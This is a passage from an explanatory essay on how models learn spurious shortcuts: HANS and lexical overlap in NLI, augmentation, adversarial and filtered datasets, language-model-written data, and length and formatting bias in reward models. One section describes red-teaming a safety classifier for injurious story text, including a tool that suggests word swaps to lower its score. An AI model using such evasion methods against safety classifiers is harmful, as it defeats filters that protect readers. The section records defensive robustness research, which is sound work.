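| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
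| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

The share p of the 392,702 training examples that are counterexamples to the lexical-overlap shortcut is about 0.07%. A model that gave every example with complete overlap an 89% chance of entailment would add only about 0.002 to its average loss, while guessing among the three labels gives an average loss of 1.10.

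The pressure to learn the intended rule is even weaker than this small penalty suggests. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" when the hypothesis drops a negation.

### HANS: a test made of counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues wrote a program to generate HANS, a test set that checks whether models had learned these shortcuts. It has ten templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. One template is "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", followed by a hypothesis that drops the first noun. The program filled each template 1,000 times, for a total of 30,000 examples. Any noun in the core vocabulary could plausibly do any of the actions, so a model could not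 reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible.

They trained four models on MultiNLI. One was BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text and was then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the task. BERT scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it scored at least 95% for each shortcut when the shortcut gave the right answer, but at most 16% when it gave the wrong one. Guessing randomly between entailment and non-entailment would score 50%. Difficulty can't explain this imbalance, because crowd workers also found HANS hard, scoring 76%, but did equally well whether or not the premise entailed the hypothesis.

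These scores come from small models from 2019 or earlier, and the later NLI experiments on HANS used models with at most a few hundred million parameters. The results show how the data shaped those models, but not how well the much larger language models of 2025 and 2026 handle such sentences. A high HANS score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the test has been public since 2019 and its templates may have been in the model's training data.

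McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 new examples from the same 30 templates to the training data, which made it about 8% larger. The table shows accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, for BERT and for a model that ignores word order.

| Shortcut | BERT, original data | BERT, examples added | No word order, original data | No word order, examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
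| Lexical overlap | 16% | 100% | 1% | 26% |
| Subsequence | 4% | 100% | 2% | 74% |
| Constituent | 16% | 100% | 3% | 100% |

BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed. But the last column shows that HANS has cues of its own. A model without word order can't tell who paid whom, which explains its score of 26%, yet it got every constituent case right where the shortcut fails and 96% right where the shortcut gives the correct answer. Individual words probably reveal the answer in many of these cases. For example, a premise that starts with "Probably" does not entail the rest of the sentence, while one that starts with "Certainly" does. A model can therefore get a perfect score on these templates without any grasp of sentence structure.

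### The rule or the template?

A better test is to leave some templates out of the added data. McCoy and colleagues did this in five experiments, withholding six templates at a time. These are some of BERT's results on the withheld ones:

| Withheld template | Correct answer | Original data | Other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
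| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | Not entailed | 25% | 97% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | Not entailed | 39% | 8% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

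The first two rows suggest that BERT learned something general about subjects and objects. The last two, from separate experiments, suggest that it did not do the same for passive sentences. When the added data contained only entailed passives, BERT accepted all the non-entailed ones, and when it contained only non-entailed passives, BERT rejected all the entailed ones. BERT apparently learned to give every passive the label that passives had in the added data, so the generator had replaced one shortcut with another.

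The benefit extended somewhat beyond HANS. On a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, like most of those in HANS, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### A hundred runs on the same data

A single training run is an unreliable way to measure such effects. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

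| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap, not entailed | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrases, not entailed | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passives, not entailed | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Pairs of these models agreed on 93% of the MultiNLI labels on average, so ordinary testing barely revealed their differences. As in Li and colleagues' bracket experiment, chance strongly influenced how the models behaved outside the training distribution. The 0% result for swapped subjects and objects in the first HANS experiment was at the low end of a wide range.

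The differences also appear in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues compared these 100 models by looking for paths between their weights along which the loss stays low. The models that did relatively well on lexical overlap formed one connected group, and the models that relied on overlap formed another. This suggests that the two groups learned different solutions, but it does not show what either group computes.

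The standard deviation on the lexical-overlap cases was 12 percentage points, so an average over five runs has a standard error of about 5 points. A difference of that size between two training sets could easily be due to chance.

### A few hundred swapped sentences

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) considered two explanations for BERT's failure. Its pre-trained representations might lack the necessary grammar, in which case it would need many examples of each construction. Or it might represent the grammar but have seen too few NLI training examples that require it, in which case a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others as well.

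Their most successful method took a hypothesis from MultiNLI, used it as a new premise, and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the label "neutral". They used 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs and trained 15 models on each set. The label was sometimes wrong, as when "the buyer met the seller" entails "the seller met the buyer".

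| Pairs added | Subject and object swapped | All lexical overlap, not entailed | All lexical overlap, entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 28% | 96% |
| 101 | 53% | 46% | 93% |
| 405 | 100% | 71% | 77% |
| 1,215 | 100% | 73% | 77% |

About 400 examples, or 0.1% of the training data, were enough to improve performance on the construction they illustrated, and tripling the number made little difference. MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84% throughout. Shuffling the words of existing examples and giving them random labels produced no reliable improvement, so the type of example mattered.

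The last column shows the cost. Every added pair had complete word overlap and the label "neutral", so a model could lower its loss simply by becoming less willing to predict entailment when the words overlap. To separate this from better discrimination, it helps to look at entailed and non-entailed cases together. The following figures are for 1,215 added pairs:

| HANS cases | Not entailed | Entailed | Average of the two |
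|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 71% → 88% |
| Relative clauses | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 51% → 40% |
| All subsequence cases | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 52% → 54% |
| All constituent cases | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 56% → 58% |

The first two rows are good evidence that a little data can teach a model more than the template used to make it. The added pairs contained only swaps, but the models became much better at two other constructions. Min and colleagues reasonably conclude that BERT already represented the relevant grammar. On the subsequence cases, however, the models had mostly shifted towards answering "not entailed", and on passives they became worse at telling the two answers apart. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of passives may be too weak for a little added data to help.

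Adding matching entailed examples might have prevented some of this damage. With 405 pairs from a mixed dataset that combined swaps with both entailed and non-entailed passives, accuracy stayed at 92% on entailed lexical-overlap cases and reached 64% on non-entailed ones. The average, 78%, is slightly better than the 74% from 405 swaps alone.

### The counterexamples already in the data

Designers can also make better use of the counterexamples they have. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found 727 non-entailed MultiNLI examples with complete word overlap. This is nearly three times McCoy and colleagues' count, perhaps because the two groups matched words differently, but still only 0.2% of the data.

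They fine-tuned several models for up to 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four. Overall accuracy on HANS was 50% for a BERT-sized model without pre-training, 62.5% for BERT, 71.4% for a larger BERT, and 77.1% for the larger version of RoBERTa, a similar model pre-trained on ten times as much text. BERT had scored 53.8% in an earlier test with ordinary fine-tuning.

MultiNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes, while HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. This resembles the late stage of training in Chou and Hoang's parity task. As with the bracket models, stopping when ordinary accuracy levels off would lose most of the benefit.

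To check that the counterexamples were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed examples from MultiNLI, starting with those that had the highest overlap. Once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models did little better than chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. The percentage probably refers to the entire training set, in which case it would be about 25,000 examples, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. The models may therefore have learned from examples with partial overlap too.

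Pre-training thus helped the models learn from rare examples, but they still needed those examples. The improvement also depended on which kinds of counterexamples the data contained. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples were lexical-overlap cases, and BERT did best on the lexical-overlap cases in HANS, at 76%, compared with 53% on subsequence cases.

A few hundred counterexamples were not enough for a harder task, recognising paraphrases. Tu and colleagues trained models on pairs of questions from Quora, including 247 counterexamples that used the same words but differed in meaning. The test set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" BERT scored 36% on it and the larger RoBERTa 40%, both below chance. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%,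 but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, so each counterexample covers less of what the model has to learn.

Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT's PAWS score from 36% to 46%. Almost all of this gain disappeared when Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, while removing 228 random pairs had only a small effect. The extra datasets seem to have helped mainly by making it easier for BERT to learn from those few counterexamples.

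### How easily a model can extract the right feature

The number of counterexamples needed therefore depends on the model as well as the data. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a feature's extractability and the amount of evidence for it in the fine-tuning data predict whether a fine-tuned model will use it. Extractability is how easily a classifier can read the feature from the pre-trained model's representations. A model may represent both word overlap and grammatical roles but use overlap, because overlap is easier to extract and few training examples contradict it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same idea to models trained with rewards instead of labels.

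This account fits the results on HANS. If BERT's representations make subjects and objects easy to extract, a few hundred swaps should be enough, and if they make the roles in passive sentences hard to extract, the same number should have little effect. Min and colleagues did not measure extractability, so this is an explanation after the fact.

More pre-training can shift a model's preference even when fine-tuning provides no counterexamples. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) first checked that RoBERTa models represented both a grammatical feature and a surface feature, then fine-tuned them on sentences for which both features gave the same labels. It found that pre-training can produce a preference for the grammatical rule, but only with abundant data.

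*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) found that adding counterexamples often made models worse before it made them better. When counterexamples made up about 1% of the data or less, models tended to switch to a new shortcut instead of the intended feature. Min and colleagues' 0.1% is well within this range. Their results on prepositional phrases and relative clauses show that so few counterexamples can do better than that, but the losses on entailed cases are the kind of side effect we would expect from this finding.

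### Tracing a shortcut through a text classifier

None of these NLI experiments located the shortcut inside the model, but *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) did so for a simpler cue in film reviews. Friedman and colleagues had found that the names of certain actors and directors strongly predicted the label in a standard set of film reviews. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens created such a cue deliberately by inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to classify the reviews.

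Only 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, about 0.3%, contained an inserted name. The effect was still large:

| Test reviews | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the drop was 72 points. Mixing the labels reduced the effect, but an 80% to 20% imbalance still lowered accuracy somewhat. The effect disappeared only when each name appeared equally often with both labels, the simplest form of cue balancing.

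Eshuijs and colleagues then used a form of activation patching that tests one route through the model at a time. They took positive reviews containing the "negative" name and patched in activations from copies of the same reviews with an unrelated name of the same length. A few attention heads in the last layers had most of the direct effect on the answer. These heads attended more to the inserted name than to unrelated names, and their output pushed the answer towards "negative". They relied on information from feed-forward layers, especially the first. The model apparently retrieved an association with the name early on, and the late heads carried it to the position where the model gives its answer.

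Patching this route alone into reviews with an unrelated name reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so it accounts for much of the shortcut but not all of it. When Eshuijs and colleagues disabled the late heads, the average drop from a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than 1 point. This is much stronger evidence than a better score after retraining, because disabling the heads removed most of the shortcut's effect and left the rest of the classification almost intact.

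The method worked well partly because the cue was a name in a known position. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so a model has to compare them before it can use the shortcut. The attention heads that make this comparison may be harder to separate from the ones the model needs for the intended rule.

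## Text collected to defeat a classifier, and text written by models

The repairs for word overlap all started from a known shortcut. Designers who don't know which cues a model relies on can instead change where the text comes from. They can pay people to write examples the model gets wrong, filter out examples that are too easy, or have a language model write new ones. These methods remove some cues but introduce others.

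### Writing examples that the current model gets wrong

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built a harder NLI dataset, *Adversarial NLI*, by having crowd workers try to write examples that a model would mislabel. A worker saw a short passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit. If the model gave a different label, at least two other people checked that the target label was right. If the model gave the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and used it in the next round.

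The workers' job got harder after round 1, with verified errors falling from 18.3% of the examples to 8.1% in round 2. They rose slightly to 8.6% in round 3, which added passages from news, fiction and other new sources. The test sets contain only verified errors, with the labels balanced so that guessing scores 33%. The training sets also include the failed attempts, which make up most of what the workers wrote.

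RoBERTa was the opponent in rounds 2 and 3, so its scores on those rounds are low by construction. BERT, the opponent in round 1, gives a fairer picture of what each round taught:

| BERT's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| Round 1 added | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
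| All three rounds added | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% | 85.6% |

Each round of adversarial data helped mainly with its own kind of example. After training on the first two rounds, BERT was still at chance on round 3, and it gained 12.7 points there only when it trained on round 3 itself. Accuracy on the ordinary tests fell by about a point at most.

The hypothesis-only test shows what happened to the cues. These scores are for RoBERTa:

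| Input and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Hypothesis only, all data | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Hypothesis only, SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

The habits of SNLI and MultiNLI writers no longer predicted the label, but the adversarial writers had their own habits. On rounds 2 and 3, showing the model the premise raised its score by less than 3 points. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests are very hard, and they point out that RoBERTa trained only on the adversarial data still scores 86% on MultiNLI. That score shows the data is useful for training, but cues in the hypothesis could still account for most of the model's gain over guessing on rounds 2 and 3.

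The workers also concentrated on particular weaknesses. In a sample of 500 examples from each round, 38% of round 1 examples involved numbers or quantities, and more than half in every round required outside knowledge.

### Whether adversarial data helps elsewhere

A dataset of questions that one model gets wrong may not represent the task as a whole. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowd workers to write either questions that fool a model or ordinary ones. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse across 12 other datasets.

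Selecting only the successful attacks did much of the damage on ordinary questions. When the workers were trying to fool BERT, RoBERTa models trained on the results gave exactly the right answer to these shares of the original validation questions:

| Training questions | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.0% |
| Random sample from the workers trying to fool BERT | 50.6% |
| Only the questions that fooled BERT | 41.4% |

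Adding any of these sets to the original training data brought the score to about 73%, so mixing protected the models on this test. Even when mixed in, the adversarial data was not generally better than ordinary data on the 12 other datasets.

More rounds may change the result. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of NLI collection on ten passages. One group of workers wrote examples without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that improved after every round. NLI researchers wrote about 1,000 test examples without trying to fool a model. Training on the first group's examples gave the best accuracy over the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the model trained on the third group's examples made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the first group's.

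A likely reason is that a trick stops working once the improving model has learned the answer, so the workers have to find another. Wallace and colleagues found that this data had more varied wording and fewer cues. However, the test used the same ten passages as the training data. The result shows that many rounds can cover the possible hypotheses about a few passages well, but covering the language in general would take far more.

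### How much a single word should reveal

Adversarial collection relies on people to notice a model's weaknesses. Filtering starts from existing text, so it needs a criterion for which examples are suspect. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes one for tasks meant to test language understanding: no single word should carry any information about the label. "Amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader also understands it in a sarcastic or negated sentence.

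They model a writer's habits as a tendency to reject certain ideas. Suppose that half of all possible reviews containing "amazing" are positive. When the writer thinks of a negative one, they discard it with probability r and start again. All the positive reviews survive, along with a share 1 − r of the negative ones, so the share of positive reviews among those written with "amazing" is

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

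If r is 0.5, 67% of these reviews are positive. Collecting more reviews from the same people won't help, because the share only gets closer to 67% as the dataset grows.

It also makes weaker cues detectable. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs n times has a suspicious association with one label if that label's share exceeds

1/3 + z × √(2/(9n)),

where z is about 5 after correcting for the 28,000 different words in SNLI. A word that occurs 100 times must go with one label 57% of the time to cross this line, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. The strongest evidence for neutral hypotheses came from "for" and "to", which fits the purpose clauses that Gururangan and colleagues had noticed.

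Such slight associations seem to affect models. When Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI model only a single word as input, the words most strongly associated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the least associated words. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

The criterion is too strict for some purposes. A program that sorts real reviews should use the word "amazing", because it does predict praise. The criterion is also incomplete, since a dataset in which every word is perfectly balanced could still reward word overlap.

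### Removing the examples that are too easy

AFLite, a filtering program, needs no list of suspicious words. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a tenth of the data and use its final activations to represent each remaining example.
2. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and test it on the other.
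3. Score each example by how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and repeat until few high scores remain.

The repetition matters because removing examples can create new cues, as Gururangan and colleagues warned. The next set of classifiers can detect these cues, and the program can then remove the examples that contain them. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on a dataset filtered only once, compared with 62.6% on one filtered with the full procedure.

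| | Original SNLI | Random 92,000 training examples | Filtered to 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the evaluation examples, so the last column mostly shows that the test became harder. It became harder for people too, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. The remaining examples are therefore biased towards difficult and probably also disputed cases. A model that sees only the hypothesis still predicts the right label almost half the time.

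Tests from outside SNLI are more informative about the model. With a milder filter that kept 182,000 examples, accuracy on the non-entailed cases in HANS rose for all three versions of the overlap shortcut:

| HANS, not entailed | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

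The comparison with the random subset is impressive, but Le Bras and colleagues report only the non-entailed cases. Some of the gain could therefore come from a general shift towards predicting "not entailed", as it did when Min and colleagues added swapped sentences.

### Amplifying the cues in training

Filtering may also make the remaining cues harder to study. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue that no one can remove every cue from a dataset, and that models will use the subtle ones that remain, which designers can no longer see or measure. Instead of filtering, they recommend evaluating models by training them on examples that follow the cues and testing them on examples that contradict those cues.

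In one version, they group similar examples using a model's activations and find the majority label in each group. Examples with a minority label count as counterexamples, which they remove from the training set and use as the test. (For Adversarial NLI, they removed only the rarest label in each group.) They trained RoBERTa on what was left, about four fifths of the data:

| Dataset | Test | Full training set | Counterexamples removed |
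|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Counterexamples | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| Adversarial NLI | Counterexamples | 44.3% | 12.3% |

Accuracy on the ordinary tests fell by only 2 to 4 points across their methods. Randomly removing the same amount of data barely changed accuracy on either test, so the missing counterexamples must explain the large drops.

This shows that even Adversarial NLI contains patterns that a model will exploit once the exceptions to them are removed. It is weaker evidence that models trained on the full dataset relied on those patterns. Removing a label from a group of similar examples strengthens the link between the group and the other labels, so the procedure partly creates the cue it tests.

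The method does show that filtering can do little when p is close to zero, because there is almost nothing useful to keep. When Reif and Schwartz filtered the cue-following MultiNLI examples and kept the third on which a model's confidence had varied most during training, accuracy on the counterexamples rose only from 50.5% to 51.4%. Putting back 20% of the removed counterexamples closed about half of the gap, but even putting back 70% did not close it completely.

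They don't suggest collecting biased data on purpose or using these training sets for finished products. A designer could therefore filter the data for the final model and use an amplified version to compare training methods.

### Asking a language model for more

A language model can write new examples instead of choosing among old ones. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) started with the MultiNLI examples on which a RoBERTa model's confidence had varied most during training. For each one, they found four similar examples with the same label and asked GPT-3 to write another of the same kind. They kept the half for which RoBERTa's predictions seemed least settled. Crowd workers then labelled these, corrected a few and discarded the bad ones, leaving 107,885 examples.

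RoBERTa models trained on WANLI did better on all eight outside tests than those trained on MultiNLI, even though MultiNLI is four times larger. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS and from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI. Adding MultiNLI to the WANLI training data lowered the HANS score to 82.0%, so the easy examples seem to have diluted the useful ones. Liu and colleagues could not afford to test the steps separately, so the gain may come from the choice of seeds, the filter, the human labels or some combination.

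A simple classifier given only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on a balanced version of WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an equally large sample of MultiNLI. But a classifier given only the premise scored 42.9% on the same WANLI data. MultiNLI pairs each premise with hypotheses for all three labels, so the premise alone doesn't help predict the label. GPT-3 wrote a new premise for each WANLI example, which made the premise predictive. Words such as "second" and "was" also became associated with particular labels, for no obvious reason. GPT-3 was bad at imitating contradictions, which make up only 15% of the data.

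Without the selection and checking, the results can be much worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had three language models write hypotheses using the original instructions for SNLI's crowd workers. Without seeing the premise, BERT correctly labeled 86% to 96% of the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% of the human ones.

GPT-4 often contradicted a premise by putting people in a swimming pool. "Swimming" appears more than 16,000 times in the roughly 134,000 training hypotheses it wrote, 92% of the time in contradictions. If each label accounts for a third of the data, about one contradiction in three uses the word. Mistral, a smaller model, more often had people sitting on a bench. Some cues came from the instructions, as they had with the crowd workers. For example, "someone" and "catch" appeared in the sample neutral answer and became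 signs of neutral hypotheses in Llama 2's data.

The labels themselves were good. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. The problem is visible only across thousands of examples, so checking labels one at a time won't reveal it. For example, "two women are swimming in a pool" does contradict a premise about two women hiking.

These three generators date from 2023, and newer models may vary their wording more. But a model that answers each request separately has no record of how often it has used the pool, so later work tends to control the output in some way. *SEA-NLI* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that carefully selected synthetic data can reduce cues, especially with filtering or human oversight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) combines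 model-written counterexamples with balancing to counter human habits, such as using "nobody is" only in contradictions.

### An injury classifier under attack

Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a task where even rare failures would count. A language model continues a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence, and a classifier must reject the sentence if it introduces an injury to a character. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, began with 166,210 labelled snippets based on fan fiction, about 10% of them injurious. They then added training examples from three kinds of attack:

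| Attack | Training examples | Share injurious |
|---|---|---|
| People write snippets that fool the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases the successful ones | 12,514 | 21% |
| People rewrite snippets with the help of a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. To keep the comparison fair, Ziegler and colleagues removed an ordinary snippet for every one they added.

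They also set a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence that scored above roughly 0.2%. This discards about a quarter of the harmless snippets, but the generator can write another sentence, and human raters saw no clear loss of quality.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary snippets | 2 | 2 |
| Time for a person to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
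| Time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The first measure had almost no room to improve. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%. If adversarial training had halved the rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An 80% chance of detecting such a change would require about 57,000 injurious examples per classifier, or more than two million random snippets, if each classifier had a separate test sample.

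People looking for failures try unusual wordings and implied injuries instead of waiting for the generator to produce a failure. These are rare in ordinary stories but common in the added training data, so the time people take to find a failure is sensitive to changes that random sampling would almost never detect.

The difficulty of finding failures also depends on who is searching. The failures the contractors still found were mostly indirect, such as a character meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies that he has died. But when Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier themselves with different tactics, they still found failures with direct injuries. The doubled search time shows that the contractors' methods became less productive, but it doesn't give a failure rate for other methods.

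The attacks may also have added a cue. Most of the tool-assisted rewrites were injurious, compared with a tenth of the original snippets, so signs of editing, such as an oddly chosen word, could predict an injury. A classifier that learned to associate such wording with injury would be harder to fool with the tool, even if it were no better at recognizing injuries. Its error rates on ordinary stories would hardly change, because few of them contain edited sentences.

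### A different mechanism or a better-hidden shortcut

All of this evidence comes from the models' answers. None of these projects found the attention heads that carried a cue and showed that disabling them removed most of the cue's effect, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with actors' names.

WANLI's result on HANS is the strongest evidence that a model learned a better rule. Half of the HANS examples are entailed and half are not, so a model that scores 89.3% overall must get at least 78.6% of each half right. It could not do that simply by answering "not entailed" more often. The model distinguishes the two kinds of example better than before, although it may be using other regularities in the HANS templates.

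The final injury classifier looks more like a patched version of the earlier ones than one with a new mechanism. Snippets written to fool it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its remaining failures were ones the earlier classifiers also had. This doesn't prove that the mechanism stayed the same, because a classifier with a new mechanism could still fail on cases too subtle for a model of its size. Ziegler and colleagues think the model's limited ability explains many of the failures.

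To settle the question for a particular cue, a researcher could train a model on GPT-4's hypotheses and use patching to find the heads through which "swimming in a pool" favours contradiction. They could then add examples in which the premise does put people in a pool, retrain the model and patch the same heads again. If those heads still favour contradiction but other heads now outweigh them, the shortcut has survived and could determine the answer again on unfamiliar sentences. If the phrase no longer has an effect through any head, the model has stopped using it.

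## Reward models: what preference pairs leave unpunished

Labeling a chatbot's response as good or bad is harder than labeling whether a sentence mentions an injury, so developers usually ask which of two responses is better. A reward model learns from these preference pairs to score individual responses. Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. When people choose the better responses, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

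### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance. The loss on a pair is −ln of the probability that the formula gives to the response the labeller chose. Only the difference between the scores matters, so if both responses are bulleted lists, the pair provides little evidence about how much a list should raise or lower a score.

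Suppose a reward model uses two clues, which response seems better and which is longer. The labeller always picks the response that really is better, but the model's impression of quality is right only 80% of the time, regardless of length. The score difference is

r(A) − r(B) = a × quality + b × length,

where "quality" is +1 if A seems better and −1 if B does, and "length" is +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. Let p be the share of pairs that set a good short response against a poor long one. These are the counterexamples to "longer is better". The weights with the lowest average loss are the log odds that each clue is right:

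a = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and b = ln((1 − p) / p).

The last column shows how the model handles a good short response and a poor long one when it estimates their quality correctly.

| Counterexamples (p) | Weight on length (b) | Probability given to the good short response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 31% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 63% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 73% |
| 50% | 0 | 80% |

At p = 10%, the model always picks the longer response, which is correct for 90% of the pairs. Relying on its estimate of quality would be correct for only 80%. More pairs from the same source would not help, because b depends only on p, but a more accurate estimate of quality would. If that estimate were right 99% of the time, a would be 4.60 and would easily outweigh length.

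### Where the pairs come from

The oldest source of preference pairs is people comparing samples. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer response won in three datasets. It won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to questions, and 59.6% in data from the technical forum Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counted as better. It won 63.1% of the time in the third dataset, where a program produced both responses and made one worse by changing the prompt, for instance by asking for unhelpful output.

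A second source is a model acting as judge. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared average lengths in words:

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | 192 | 160 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4, overall verdict | 325 | 239 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, ratings on four separate criteria | 198 | 175 |

Longer responses may deserve to win more often, so these gaps alone do not prove that the judge is biased. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested responses against copies with only the formatting removed. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76%. A dataset labeled by this judge would contain few pairs in which a plain response beats an equally good formatted one. Recent judges still tend to prefer longer responses. In medical evaluations, *The Judge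 Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling a response's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning responses in clinical comparisons were longer and that preference was negatively associated with safety ratings.

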